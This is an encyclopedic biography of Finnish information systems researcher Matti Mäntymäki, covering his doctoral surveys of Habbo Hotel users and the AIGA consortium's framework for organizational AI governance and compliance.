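# Matti Mäntymäki: career and research in information systems and AI governance

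## Training and academic career in Turku

Matti Mäntymäki is Professor of Information Systems Science at the Turku School of Economics, the business school of the University of Turku in Finland. He began his research career by surveying teenagers in online worlds. From 2020 he led AIGA (Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing), a research consortium of universities, companies and a public agency. Much of his work since then has been on organizational AI governance, meaning the rules, practices, processes and tools that keep an organization's use of AI in line with its aims, the law and its ethical principles.

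Information systems science is the study of how people and organizations adopt, use and manage information technology. Researchers in the field, who seldom build the technology themselves, study why people adopt or abandon it, what they will pay for, and who in an organization should be responsible for it. In 2011, for example, Mäntymäki presented a paper on electronic patient records from the point of view of the health care professionals who use them to manage medication information.

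Information systems science at Turku is part of the business school. An advertisement for a tenure-track post, which the recruitment site Academic Positions carried in spring 2025, places the subject in the Department of Management and Entrepreneurship, together with entrepreneurship and with management and organization. It lists Mäntymäki as the contact for applicants' questions. His own degree is also from this area, a D.Sc. in economics and business administration.

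### From Nokia to a doctorate

Mäntymäki worked at Nokia before he became a full-time researcher. Nokia gave him a long study leave and then extended it, for which he thanks two line managers in the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Continuous Use and Purchasing Behaviour in Social Virtual Worlds* (2011). He does not describe his work at the company. In May 2011 he wrote that his doctoral studies had taken four years, so they began in about 2007.

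He did the work at the Turku School of Economics and the Turku Centre for Computer Science, a joint research and doctoral training centre of the city's universities. Both funded him, as did ten foundations and funds, including the Nokia Foundation, the Jenny and Antti Wihuri Foundation and the Finnish Work Environment Fund.

The thesis had three supervisors. Mäntymäki credits Jussi Puhakainen with the "initial spark" and with guidance throughout. Hannu Salmela advised him on the manuscript and helped him take it through pre-examination, in which outside scholars judge whether a Finnish thesis is ready for its public defence. Reima Suomi had accepted him as a doctoral student and later reviewed the manuscript. The pre-examiners were Matti Hämäläinen of Aalto University and Piet Ribbers of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Christer Carlsson of Åbo Akademi University, the Swedish-language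 university in Turku, agreed to be the opponent, the scholar who questions the candidate at the defence. Mäntymäki received the doctorate in 2011.

Mäntymäki came to his thesis subject partly by chance. He writes that when he started, he knew nothing of Habbo Hotel or of social virtual worlds, online spaces where users meet as avatars without a set game goal. His entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, fits that account (*Matti Mäntymäki*). His 2008 papers include two on trust in online services, one of them written with Reetta Raitoharju, a colleague who got him started with quantitative methods. By 2009 he was publishing on virtual worlds with Jani Merikivi, a fellow researcher at Turku who had introduced him to Habbo. Sulake, the company that ran Habbo, let the two study its users, and five of its staff helped collect the data. The thesis examined why teenagers kept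 using Habbo and why they bought things there.

A doctoral student who wants to survey the users of a commercial service needs the company's goodwill, and Mäntymäki got it early. His later projects also depended on companies giving him access, though by then he was studying the organizations themselves.

Several people in the acknowledgements remained his co-authors for years. Jari Salo, then at Aalto University, had been an unofficial supervisor and commented on several versions of the manuscript. He later published with Mäntymäki on teenagers' purchases, electronic reading devices and the harmful side of social media. Kai Riemer of the University of Sydney hosted Mäntymäki for a research collaboration in Australia and wrote with him on Habbo and later on social networks inside companies. His most frequent co-author has been Najmul Islam, with about thirty joint papers listed in dblp between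 2011 and 2023. Salmela, his former supervisor, was still writing with him in 2023, on smart rings that track sleep.

### Posts since the doctorate

Mäntymäki's official profiles don't date his posts, so his career after 2011 is easier to follow through his publications. He was still at the Turku School of Economics at the end of 2011, when he and Riemer presented *Fun and Friends and Stuff*, a paper on Habbo, at a conference in Sydney (Mäntymäki and Riemer, 2011). He had the same affiliation two years later as a co-author of *Conceptualizing Perceived Benefits and Investigating Its Role in Adoption of Tablet Computers* (Salo, Kajalo and colleagues, 2013). Neither paper gives his job title, and the posts he held in the mid-2010s remain unclear.

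Mäntymäki was an assistant professor by October 2019, according to the biographical note in *How do small and medium-sized game companies use analytics?* (Mäntymäki, Hyrynsalmi and Koskenvoima, 2019). By June 2022 he was an associate professor, the title he used when signing *Defining organizational AI governance* (2022), a summary of his research for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. He became a full professor between then and May 2024, when his University of Turku staff page, *Matti Mäntymäki*, already listed him as professor. Neither that page nor his research group's site gives the exact date of the appointment. These are the three levels at which the university recruits to its tenure track.

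The 2022 summary also lists him as principal investigator of the Digital Economy and Society Research Group at Turku, which he now directs. He carries out his work on AI governance in this group, as well as his studies of social media and other consumer technology. The public profiles don't give the date he took charge of it either.

Mäntymäki is also a docent in information systems at the University of Oulu, in northern Finland, a title he translates as adjunct professor. Finnish universities grant it to scholars who have shown that they can teach and do independent research. The title carries no salary, and docents commonly work elsewhere. The year he received it is not public either, but his regular co-author Salo was working at Oulu's business school by 2013.

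### Teaching

Mäntymäki is responsible for two courses, according to his Digital Economy and Society Research Group profile, *Matti Mäntymäki*. The undergraduate course covers the fundamentals of how businesses and other organizations obtain, use and manage management information systems. Students attend lectures, solve a case in teams and practise on SAP ERP, a widely used program that keeps a company's orders, stock and accounts in one shared set of records. The graduate course covers the economic and business consequences of digitalization. He also teaches in the school's executive education programmes and supervises master's and doctoral theses.

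An older version of his profile on the Digital Economy and Society Research Group's website describes his earlier teaching, much of which was practical. He coordinated and lectured on a course in enterprise resource planning software, such as SAP's, with 100 to 120 students at a time. Students processed a simulated delivery from start to finish in one module and played a business simulation game in another. He also coached teams of first-year students on assignments that involved partner companies, and designed an intensive course on social media research for master's and doctoral students.

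Mäntymäki supervised Antti Koskenvoima's master's thesis on game analytics, the use of data about players' behaviour to improve a game or its income. He then helped Koskenvoima refine the main results into a conference paper, which was published in 2015 and won an award. The paper was based on five interviews with game professionals in Finland. The two later worked with Sami Hyrynsalmi, a software business researcher, on a longer article, published in 2019.

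### Conference proceedings

Mäntymäki co-edited the proceedings of an annual conference on e-business, e-services and e-society for every edition from 2014, in Sanya, China, to 2024, in Heerlen, the Netherlands. A working group of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) runs the conference. dblp lists thirteen volumes, because the 2020 proceedings filled two and the 2019 workshops had their own. Hongxiu Li, who had encouraged him during his doctorate, co-edited the 2014 volume, and Yogesh Dwivedi has co-edited every volume since 2016.

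The books' titles follow the field's concerns fairly closely. The 2015 volume is about open and big data, and the 2016 volume is about the good and bad sides of social media. Responsible AI first appeared in a title in 2021, a year after AIGA began.

The conference is also one of his main outlets. Twenty of his own papers appeared there between 2013 and 2024, out of the 53 conference papers that dblp lists for him up to spring 2025. Several of his projects were published as early results at conferences like this before they reached a journal. For instance, an interview study of AI in the Saudi public sector appeared at the 2021 conference as preliminary findings and in *Government Information Quarterly* a year later. dblp also lists 46 journal articles. He counts more than 100 peer-reviewed articles, in journals that include *Information Systems Journal*, *International Journal of Information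 Management* and *Computers in Human Behavior*.

### Research areas and methods

Mäntymäki lists three current research areas in his group profile. One is AI governance and socially responsible AI. Another is how individuals use technology, especially social media and freemium services, which are free in their basic form and charge for extras. The third is the dynamics of blockchain and cryptocurrency communities, the people who develop and use digital currencies and the shared ledgers that record them.

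Mäntymäki's recent publications are unevenly spread across his three research areas. The University of Turku lists several 2026 papers on AI governance and two on sleep tracking, which falls under individual technology use. He published on splits in the Bitcoin community in 2019 and on blockchain in health care in 2020, but his latest blockchain title in dblp is a 2022 conference paper, and the university's research portal lists none from 2023 onwards. He has also taken up a subject outside these areas, with articles in marketing journals on "value co-creation", the idea that customers help to produce the value of what they buy.

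Mäntymäki calls himself a proponent of "theoretical and methodological pluralism". He thinks a field does better with several theories and several ways of gathering evidence than with one approved kind. By his own account, he started with survey studies that used theory from social psychology and focused on individuals. He later added qualitative research, which uses material such as interviews and documents, and began to study whole organizations.

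The publication record largely supports this account, but the break between his early and later work was less sharp than it suggests. His thesis was mainly statistical, but it included a qualitative part on the reasons users gave for visiting Habbo and spending money in it. He also continued to work with surveys, and in 2024 he and Shan Feng published a questionnaire for measuring the stress that sleep tracking can cause.

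Mäntymäki has drawn on a wide range of theories. In an early paper, he and Merikivi applied the theory of planned behaviour, a social psychology model in which people's intentions depend on their attitudes, what others expect of them and how much control they think they have. The model suits surveys because researchers can turn each element into questions and test statistically whether the answers are related as the theory predicts. It is less useful for studying how a game company decides what to do with its data. For that, Mäntymäki and colleagues used the attention-based view of the firm, a management theory in which a company's actions depend on where its decision-makers direct their attention. They interviewed people in small and medium-sized game companies and found that the companies used analytics to understand players' behaviour, support decisions and communicate, but also treated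 it as something they had to have. A survey built on a fixed model could easily have missed this last use, because the researchers would have had to think of it before writing the questions.

Mäntymäki has also published literature reviews, which his short statement on methods does not mention. Six of his journal articles from 2020 to 2024 have "systematic literature review" in the title. In such a review, researchers follow a stated procedure to find the published studies on a question, then sort and compare them. The subjects include big data in health care, jealousy on social media and the auditing of AI.

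More recently, he has also studied the tools of qualitative research. The University of Turku lists a 2025 conference paper on automating the Gioia method with AI reasoning models. In this method, a researcher codes interviews in the speakers' own terms, groups the codes into themes, and then gathers the themes into a few broad dimensions.

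## Surveys of virtual world and platform users

Habbo Hotel was free to enter, so Sulake's income depended heavily on users who kept coming back and eventually chose to pay. Mäntymäki studied both decisions in his 2011 thesis. Earlier research was mostly about why people start using virtual worlds, and much of it concerned Second Life, which had an adult audience.

Habbo opened in 2000. By the time of the thesis, it had 200 million registered accounts and about 11 million visitors a month. Each user had a cartoonish avatar and a room to decorate, and could chat, play small games and go to events. Users bought Habbo Credits with real money and spent them on virtual furniture, clothes and pets. They could also subscribe to Habbo Club, a premium membership with more outfits, special dance moves and a larger friends list.

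### The 2008 survey

In July 2008, during the Finnish school holidays, Sulake put a link to the questionnaire on the front page of the Finnish Habbo site for one week. Respondents got no reward. Mäntymäki shared the survey with Merikivi, and after a trial on the Canadian Habbo site, they ran it on sites in several countries. The thesis uses only the Finnish answers. Users opened the Finnish questionnaire 8,928 times and submitted 3,265 responses.

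Mäntymäki kept 1,045 of these. He dropped incomplete responses because his statistical method could not handle missing answers. He also dropped everyone outside the ages of 13 to 18, because Sulake had told him that 90% of Habbo's users were in that range. However, about 45% of the respondents gave an age under 13, and 12 was the most common age. Either younger children were much more willing to answer than older users, or Sulake's figure was too high.

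### From questionnaire item to result

Mäntymäki tested 11 hypotheses with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that tests a network of assumed influences together. The researcher specifies which factors are thought to influence which others. Software then estimates the strength of each influence while taking the others into account, and calculates how closely the whole model matches the correlations in the data. Factors such as enjoyment cannot be observed directly, so the researcher asks several questions about each one and uses what the answers have in common.

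Mäntymäki's first hypothesis was that enjoyment makes users more likely to want to continue using Habbo. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate three statements, which described Habbo as enjoyable, fun and entertaining to use. Average ratings were between 5.3 and 5.6. He first checked that the three statements measured the same thing. Each had a loading (its correlation with the underlying enjoyment factor) of at least 0.88, well above the usual minimum of 0.7. He did the same for three statements about intention, such as "I will keep on using Habbo in the future."

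The software then estimated the coefficient for the arrow from enjoyment to intention at 0.449. If one user enjoys Habbo one standard deviation more than another, and the two are alike on every other factor in the model, the model predicts that the first user's intention to continue will be 0.449 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. A coefficient this large would turn up in fewer than one in a thousand samples if enjoyment made no difference, so Mäntymäki counted the hypothesis as supported.

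He tested seven other possible influences on continued use in the same way:

| Factor | What respondents rated | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Habbo is fun to use | 0.449 |
| Self-efficacy | They can easily manage in Habbo on their own | 0.147 |
| Ease of use | The interface is easy to learn | 0.130 |
| Perceived network size | How many of their friends use Habbo | 0.126 |
| Social presence | Habbo has a sense of human warmth | 0.117 |
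| Subjective norm | People important to them think they should use Habbo | 0.025 (not significant) |
| Availability | Their parents don't always let them use it | 0.001 (not significant) |
| Usefulness | Habbo helps them stay in touch with friends | −0.009 (not significant) |

### Why users stayed

Enjoyment was by far the strongest predictor. Mäntymäki names the perceived presence of friends as the other main one, but the coefficients only modestly support this. Self-efficacy and ease of use had slightly larger coefficients than network size, although the differences are too small to mean much. Answers to an open question, "why do you use Habbo?", are better evidence that friends mattered. When Mäntymäki sorted them by the reasons they contained, making new friends and meeting existing ones came up most often, ahead of fun.

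Teenagers apparently cared that their friends were in Habbo, but pressure from influential people to be there had no significant effect. Mäntymäki suggests that this may be partly because Habbo did not allow users to reveal who they were.

All four statements about usefulness concerned contact with other people, and the answers correlated at 0.71 with enjoyment. It is hard to separate the effects of two predictors that overlap this much, and the model attributed nearly all of the effect to enjoyment. Mäntymäki noticed the overlap and found a significant path from usefulness to enjoyment in a follow-up analysis, so seeing friends was probably a large part of what users enjoyed.

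Together, the eight factors explained 59.7% of the variance among respondents in their intention to continue. Mäntymäki also ran three established models of technology use on the same data, and they explained between 45% and 49%. His model had more variables, and he concedes that the older ones are simpler.

### Why they bought

The intention to keep using Habbo was the strongest predictor of the intention to buy, with a coefficient of 0.450. Perceived network size followed at 0.300. Social presence had a statistically significant coefficient of 0.088, but Mäntymäki rejected the hypothesis that it predicted the intention to buy because the effect was too small to matter. Together, the three factors explained 49.4% of the variance in the intention to buy.

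Mäntymäki reports that a single factor, the intention to continue using Habbo, accounted for more than 40% of the variance in purchase intention. This is roughly the square of the simple correlation between the two intentions (0.64), so it includes the effect of anything that influences both, such as having many friends in Habbo. He warned companies against assuming that loyal users would eventually pay, since other factors accounted for most of the variance.

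Friends mattered more to whether users bought things than to whether they kept using Habbo. Mäntymäki's explanation is that virtual possessions are worth more as status symbols when people the owner cares about are there to see them. He also read 500 randomly chosen answers about why users bought things. The most common reasons were having more fun, getting the benefits of Habbo Club, gaining status and decorating a room. One respondent wrote, "To show others I'm rich." Many said they bought nothing.

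The link between staying and buying was somewhat stronger among boys, and the link between friends and buying was somewhat stronger among girls. Mäntymäki left price out of the study and did not ask about family income, though he thought it plausible that a user's economic background affects spending.

### What the survey could not show

The respondents were self-selected. Anyone who visited the site that week could answer, and keen users were more likely to visit and respond. Mäntymäki says the results therefore do not generalize statistically to other users. He compared the backgrounds of the first 150 and last 150 respondents and found no difference. Researchers often make this comparison because they assume late respondents resemble people who never answer, but it reveals little about users who never saw the link.

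Mäntymäki's main reply is that he was targeting active users, so a sample skewed towards them was not a problem. This is reasonable for studying why people stay but weaker for studying why they buy. He wanted to understand how free users become customers, and he writes that only a minority of Habbo's users spent real money there. Yet 44% of the final sample were current members of Habbo Club, 39% were former members and only 17% had never joined, so he had rather few respondents who had not already become customers.

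Mäntymäki also used respondents' stated intentions as a proxy for their behaviour. To protect the anonymity of respondents, most of whom were minors, he had collected neither real names nor Habbo names, so he could not match their answers to later visits or purchases. He relied on earlier research in which intentions predicted behaviour reasonably well.

A single survey also cannot establish cause. The researcher assumes the direction of each arrow in the model, and a model with some arrows reversed may fit the data just as well. Mäntymäki argues that use comes before purchase, because everyone starts with a free account. That holds for a first purchase, but a teenager who has spent money on a virtual room also has a new reason to come back to it. Mäntymäki acknowledges that following users over time would have been better, but in his view he had to accept the limitations to get access to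 the data at all.

### Other Habbo studies

*Trust, Social Presence and Customer Loyalty in Social Virtual Worlds* (Mäntymäki and Salo, 2010) had already used Finnish Habbo data to study trust, drawing on answers from 2,111 users aged 12 to 18 with at least six months' experience. The response counts are almost identical to those in the thesis, so the data very probably come from the same survey. Trust in Habbo's staff, who had their own avatars and stepped in against bullying and theft, predicted both staying and buying. Trust in other users' honesty predicted only buying, which makes sense because users swapped their purchases with one another and could be cheated.

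The two also published journal articles on the thesis's main questions. *Teenagers in social virtual worlds* (Mäntymäki and Salo, 2011) covered both continued use and purchasing. In *Purchasing behavior in social virtual worlds*, Mäntymäki and Salo (2013) focused on purchasing and found that perceived network size and motivation were important, and that much of what drives use also drives purchases. They concluded that users buy virtual goods to improve an experience they already like. The sample was 1,045 users, the same number as in the thesis, so the article's agreement with the thesis adds little independent support.

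In their 2011 conference paper, Mäntymäki and Riemer analysed answers from 844 German users aged 13 to 18. Of these users, 62% were male, whereas 60% of the Finnish sample had been female. Enjoyment was again the strongest predictor of the intention to continue, at 0.363. Perceived network size had no significant effect this time, and neither did media coverage or the opinions of family and peers.

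In "Chill with Friends", Mäntymäki and Riemer (2012) surveyed 1,770 Habbo users and found that the perceived presence of others had the strongest influence, followed by media and commercials. In "Digital natives in social virtual worlds", Mäntymäki and Riemer (2014) combined a statistical model with a structured analysis of users' comments and concluded that teenagers stayed mainly for pleasure. The comments showed that much of this pleasure came with social activities inside Habbo.

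These results give conflicting rankings of the reasons. The samples differed, and a coefficient in such a model depends on which other factors the researchers include and how they word the questions. In the German survey, for instance, a statement about staying in touch with friends counted towards "utilitarian outcomes", which did have a significant effect (0.192), while the number of friends present was a separate factor. Fun and company were closely linked for these users, and the surveys could not reliably separate them.

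### Workplaces, social media and blockchain

Mäntymäki and Riemer later studied adults' use of enterprise social networks, which resemble Facebook but serve the employees of one organization. An employer gains little from such a network unless people keep contributing what they know. *Enterprise social networking* (Mäntymäki and Riemer, 2016) began with a qualitative content analysis that identified five uses: problem solving, discussion of ideas and work, events and updates, task management, and informal talk. Mäntymäki and Riemer then ran a survey to find out how these uses contributed to the network's value. The qualitative work supplied the categories for the survey, whereas in the thesis Mäntymäki had started with the statistics and used the open answers mainly to check them.

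His research on public social media has dealt more with its mixed effects on users. Earlier studies had linked self-promotion on social networking sites to both good and bad consequences. In *Duality of self-promotion on social networking sites*, Islam, Mäntymäki and Benbasat (2019) analysed the sites feature by feature to find out why. The main determinants of self-promotion were status updates, photos, comments on other people's posts and a complete profile. Status updates, photos and check-ins, which share a user's location, appealed strongly to exhibitionism. Because status updates and photos are in both groups, it would be hard for a site to encourage self-promotion without also appealing to exhibitionism.

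Mäntymäki's blockchain research focuses less on individual users. His 2019 journal article *Why do blockchains split?* examines divisions in Bitcoin. A blockchain splits when participants disagree about the rules and the shared ledger continues as two separate ones, as when Bitcoin Cash broke away in 2017. The article uses actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats people, organizations and technical objects as parts of one network and traces how they stay connected or separate. A related conference paper from the same year examines how differences among participants contribute to a split.

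## The AIGA consortium and its framework for governing AI

In 2020 Mäntymäki began studying organizations that let algorithms make or prepare their decisions. Companies and public agencies were increasingly using algorithms in this way, and the European Commission had just published a white paper on the responsible use of AI. Many people agreed that such systems should be transparent and explainable, but it was much less clear what a bank or a tax office had to do to make them so.

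AIGA was a two-year project on governing AI, with Mäntymäki as principal investigator. He argued that people had to be able to trust algorithms because they were being used in decisions that directly affect people's lives and health, for instance in traffic and health care.

According to the University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022*, the researchers wanted to develop practices for responsible and transparent AI with the organizations that would use them. They also wanted to find out how companies could sell these practices as products and services, including AI auditing. AI auditing means checking an AI system, or the way an organization governs it, against stated legal, ethical or technical criteria.

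### Funding and partners

The main funder was Business Finland, the Finnish government's agency for innovation funding and trade promotion, which helps to explain the commercial aim. The University of Turku put the total budget at about 4.5 million euros in its funding announcement, *DES Led Consortium Receives Major Research Funding for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, but at about 4.25 million on the project page. It doesn't explain the difference in either place. Zefort, a software company in the consortium, wrote that Business Finland provided the whole 4.5 million. That is probably a misreading, since the university uses the figure for the entire consortium's budget.

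The list of partners also varies. Both university pages list the universities of Turku and Helsinki, the Finnish Tax Administration and four companies: DAIN Studios, Siili Solutions, Solita and Talent Base. The announcement adds Zefort, while the project page lists Aivan Innovations instead. By April 2022 the partners included OP Financial Group, a large Finnish bank and insurer, according to the University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Is Deciding for Us* (2022).

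Several of the companies built AI systems for clients or advised on them, so they knew the practical problems. Siili, for example, had worked on algorithmic decision support in sensitive settings and wanted better methods for developing AI with ethics in mind. These companies also stood to gain if more organizations decided they needed help with AI governance.

### Mäntymäki's co-authors

Mäntymäki wrote the project's central papers with three Turku colleagues. One of them, Matti Minkkinen, came from futures research, the study of how people imagine, anticipate and prepare for possible futures. He had also studied European debates on privacy rules. His University of Turku staff page lists scenarios and privacy protection among his areas of expertise. He later led the work on AIGA's roadmap.

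Teemu Birkstedt was a Professor of Practice when the project began, a title that universities usually give to people with experience outside academia. He expected growing pressure for transparency in the EU to create a market for tools that put responsible AI into practice. He completed his doctorate in November 2024. His thesis, *Governing artificial intelligence* (2024), includes the group's definition paper as one of its four articles.

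Mika Viljanen, of the Faculty of Law, brought knowledge of regulation. In 2022 he pointed out that choosing a transparent system over an opaque one can mean giving up performance, for example if the transparent system detects 90% of cases of a disease and the opaque one detects 98%. He also warned that more detailed data about people, such as their genetic risk of disease, increases the risk of discrimination.

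### Defining organizational AI governance

In February 2022 Mäntymäki, Minkkinen, Birkstedt and Viljanen published a definition of organizational AI governance as an opinion paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Most earlier definitions were about how societies should govern AI. Johannes Schneider and colleagues had proposed a definition for businesses in 2020, but it focused on aligning AI with a company's strategy and largely left out ethics and regulation. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had defined ethical governance by its aim of ensuring "the highest standards of behavior", but the Turku group considered this definition too vague for the purpose.

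The group's definition covers the means, scope and purpose of governance. The means are rules, practices, processes and technological tools, which have to work together as a system. Software that detects bias, for instance, is of little use unless someone has a duty to read its reports and the authority to act on them. None of the earlier definitions the group reviewed had specified the role of technological tools.

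The framework covers an organization's use of AI, defined broadly to include everything from the first decision about a system's purpose, through design and maintenance, to disposal. A company that checks a system carefully before launch but not afterward is therefore governing only part of its use.

The purpose is to keep this use in line with the organization's strategy, objectives and values, with the law, and with the principles of ethical AI that the organization follows. These can conflict. For example, a lender may want the most accurate scoring method available but also have a principle of explaining every refusal. The definition does not rank the three, and the group advises organizations to consider the trade-offs carefully.

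### Where AI governance belongs

Mäntymäki and his co-authors place AI governance within two older kinds of governance, corporate and IT. Corporate governance is how an organization directs itself and answers to its owners and other stakeholders. It covers everything the organization does, including its use of AI. IT governance defines who makes decisions about information technology and who is accountable for them. It includes AI governance because AI systems are IT systems.

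Data governance only partly overlaps with AI governance. AI systems take in and produce data, but they also contain models and algorithms, which data governance does not usually cover. A bank is governing both data and AI when it checks whether its training data represent all its customers, but it is mainly governing AI when it decides how often a model may be wrong.

This arrangement is meant to avoid duplicate work. A company that already has a procedure for approving new software can add AI checks to it instead of setting up a second one. The group thinks AI needs some tools of its own for now, because AI systems can learn and change. As the field matures, IT governance may absorb AI governance.

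### Could a company with thin principles pass?

The definition's ethical requirement seems to have a weakness, because an organization has to meet the principles it follows but the definition sets no minimum for what those principles contain. A lender whose only principle was to use AI efficiently could easily meet the requirement, while a lender that had promised to explain every refusal and sometimes failed to would not meet it.

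The legal requirement limits the problem, since non-discrimination law prohibits a lender from turning people down because of their native language, however thin its principles are. But the law leaves many choices open, such as how much to tell rejected applicants beyond the legal minimum. A lender with thin principles could tell them nothing more and still meet the definition.

The wording is reasonable because an auditor can check a company against principles it has written down more easily than against "the highest standards of behavior", and because a general definition has to suit organizations with different values. However, an organization can be well governed in this sense and still have poor principles.

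### The hourglass model

A definition does not tell a company what to do on Monday morning, and the group wrote that a framework had to follow. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, presented one, the hourglass model, which they updated in February 2023. It has three layers:

- **The environment**, at the top, contains demands from outside the organization. From most to least binding, these are laws, ethical principles and guidelines, and pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors.
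- **The organization**, in the middle, is where managers decide what they want AI for and how this fits the overall strategy. They also state the organization's values and how much legal, reputational and other risk it will accept.
- **The AI system**, at the bottom, is where designers and developers put these demands and decisions into practice.

The sand in the hourglass stands for the outside demands. They pass through the narrow middle, where the organization interprets them, and into the work on each AI system. The image is not exact, because some legal demands, such as documentation rules, apply to AI systems directly. Information also has to travel upwards, so that managers know which systems they have and can take part in debates about regulation.

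The bottom layer has eight components, which Mäntymäki and colleagues divide into 67 tasks, numbered T1 to T67:

| Component | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | T1–T16 | Keep a register of all AI systems, including retired ones |
| Algorithms | T17–T30 | Set the performance an algorithm must reach before launch |
| Data operations | T31–T39 | Check that the organization has the right to use the data |
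| Risk and impacts | T40–T48 | Assess possible harm to people's health, safety and rights |
| Transparency, explainability and contestability | T49–T53 | Give people a way to contest decisions |
| Accountability and ownership | T54–T56 | Appoint someone to be responsible for each system |
| Development and operations | T57–T59 | Set approval steps for building, running and retiring systems |
| Compliance | T60–T67 | Identify the relevant laws and keep up with changes |

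The tasks cover four stages of a system's life cycle: design and model development, verification, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The stages come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. Six of the components run through the whole life cycle. Most of the work on the other two, accountability and development, happens at the design stage, when the organization appoints people and sets up procedures.

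For example, the person responsible for an algorithm chooses performance measures during design (T21 and T22), tests the algorithm before launch (T26) and monitors it in use (T29). That person also arranges regular, broader reviews called "health checks" (T30). An algorithm that still performs as it did at launch may no longer be acceptable if its users, its purpose or the law has changed.

Mäntymäki and colleagues call the framework "value-agnostic", meaning that it favours no particular ethical stance. Yet they also say that it should help organizations build transparent, accountable, fair and non-maleficent systems, and those qualities are themselves values. Some tasks go well beyond a company's own principles. In T40, for instance, the organization should consider how a system might affect equality and the distribution of wealth and power. Once it has identified the effects, however,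 the usual test is whether they fit "the organization's values and risk tolerance". The framework therefore partly shares the weakness in the definition.

### From a non-discrimination rule to named owners

Suppose a Finnish lender wants to build a system to score loan applicants. Finnish law prohibits treating people less favourably because of characteristics such as age, nationality or language. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal banned a credit company from using a method that discriminated by characteristics including native language and gender. In 2015 the company had refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man whom it would have accepted if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

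Under the hourglass model, the lender could deal with the rule as follows:

1. The Head of AI, who oversees all the lender's AI (T54), makes sure that the new system is in the register and that people have clear roles (T2). An AI System Owner (T55) is responsible for the system as a whole, and an Algorithm Owner (T56) for the scoring algorithm inside it.
2. The AI System Owner has the lender identify the relevant laws (T60). The lawyers then work out what these mean for the design (T61). They might conclude, for example, that the system must not use native language to score applicants.
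3. Both owners look for proxies, pieces of data that can stand in for others (T32). Deleting native language may not be enough. Finland's Swedish speakers live mostly near the coast, so a postcode can partly reveal an applicant's language.
4. The Algorithm Owner documents the risk of discriminatory results, with help from legal and ethical experts (T41). If an early assessment points to more than negligible effects on people's fundamental rights, the AI System Owner arranges a full review of them (T42).
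5. The AI System Owner and the lawyers check that the system's results comply with non-discrimination law (T43). They may have to test it on real data, because machine learning can produce discrimination that nobody intended.
6. The lawyers assess compliance once more before launch (T65), and the AI System Owner reviews the documents and decides whether to approve the system (T13). After launch, the owner is responsible for monitoring compliance (T66) and for regular reviews (T67).

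The named owners are probably the most useful part of the framework. If a company only announces that its AI must be fair, each department can assume that another one is handling it. Under the framework, if nobody has tested the system for discrimination, it is clear who should have made sure that someone did.

The framework does not specify how large a difference between groups the lender may accept, so the lender's lawyers still have to judge that. A single figure would be hard to justify because Finnish law allows different treatment when another law requires it or when it serves an acceptable aim by proportionate means.

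The AI System Owner also has a great deal of power, because the same person oversees development, organizes most of the checks and approves the launch. The lawyers provide some control, but none of the 67 tasks requires an outside audit. In their definition paper, Mäntymäki and his co-authors had named AI auditing as one of the next steps the field needed.

### Company tests and the AI Act

The AIGA researchers developed the model with companies that use AI or advise others on it, and repeatedly revised its tasks with practitioners. They also tested the model with a large, unnamed Finnish financial company. The company was probably OP, because the University of Turku reported in April 2022 that the researchers had tried out their tools with OP and the Finnish Tax Administration.

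Mäntymäki and colleagues do not report which tasks the company carried out, how much work they took or whether they revealed any problems. The test shows that a large company was willing to try the model, not that the model prevents discrimination or other harm. It also provides little evidence about smaller organizations, which may struggle to find people for 67 tasks. Mäntymäki and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point and call for detailed case studies of how organizations govern AI in practice.

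The researchers checked each element of the model against a draft of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The EU did not adopt the Act until 2024, and the final version has rules that the proposal lacked, including some for general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. It also requires certain organizations, including lenders that score individuals, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The framework already included a similar assessment in T42, but completing all 67 tasks does not guarantee that a company will comply with the final Act.

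The Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed these duties. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, including credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover. The lender in the example therefore has about another year to prepare, although it already has to obey non-discrimination and data protection law.

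### The roadmap and Mäntymäki's public views

After the project ended, Minkkinen (2023), in *Roadmap to competitive and socially responsible artificial intelligence*, set out what he and the consortium expected to drive responsible AI. They named six drivers:

- the move from ethical principles to governance
- the commercial potential of responsible AI, and the difficulty of realizing it
- technical standards
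- the automation of governance work
- networks of businesses that specialize in responsible AI
- pressure from stakeholders

In 2022, the researchers hoped that Finland would have such a business network within about five years, with consulting firms auditing how companies use AI.

There was little evidence of stakeholder pressure at the time. Mäntymäki and colleagues had found no studies of how aware the public was of AI governance, and they described investors' awareness as limited. In April 2022, Mäntymäki said publicly that one could assume investors and consumers would take more interest as they came to understand AI better. They might ask, for example, how a company ensures it treats job applicants fairly.

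He made these remarks in the university's article on AIGA, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He emphasized the risk created by AI's scale, since an AI system can make a million decisions almost as quickly as one. He thought human decisions carried less systemic risk because people have to consider cases individually. A biased scoring system, for example, can harm every applicant a lender has, not only those who come to one prejudiced loan officer.

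Mäntymäki also said that Finnish organizations generally want to use AI responsibly and need tools to help them do it. He knew many Finnish organizations through AIGA, but these had chosen to join a project on responsible AI, so they may not have been typical.

Mäntymäki said that European AI development rests on values such as privacy, democracy and human rights, whereas the interests of large technology companies play a major role in the United States. He said China had developed AI under state control, "disregarding all privacy". In June 2022 he also wrote that Europe was "set to become the global leader in responsible AI". This view of Europe is generous, since the Finnish credit company discriminated even though it was subject to European law, and about three years passed between the man's application and the ban.

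Mäntymäki noted that algorithms in Europe typically do preliminary work or make recommendations, and a person makes the final decision. He thought it would be "intriguing" to know how often that person departs from the recommendation. If loan officers almost always accept an algorithm's score, applicants gain little from having a person make the final decision.

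## Reviews, interviews and surveys on how organizations govern AI

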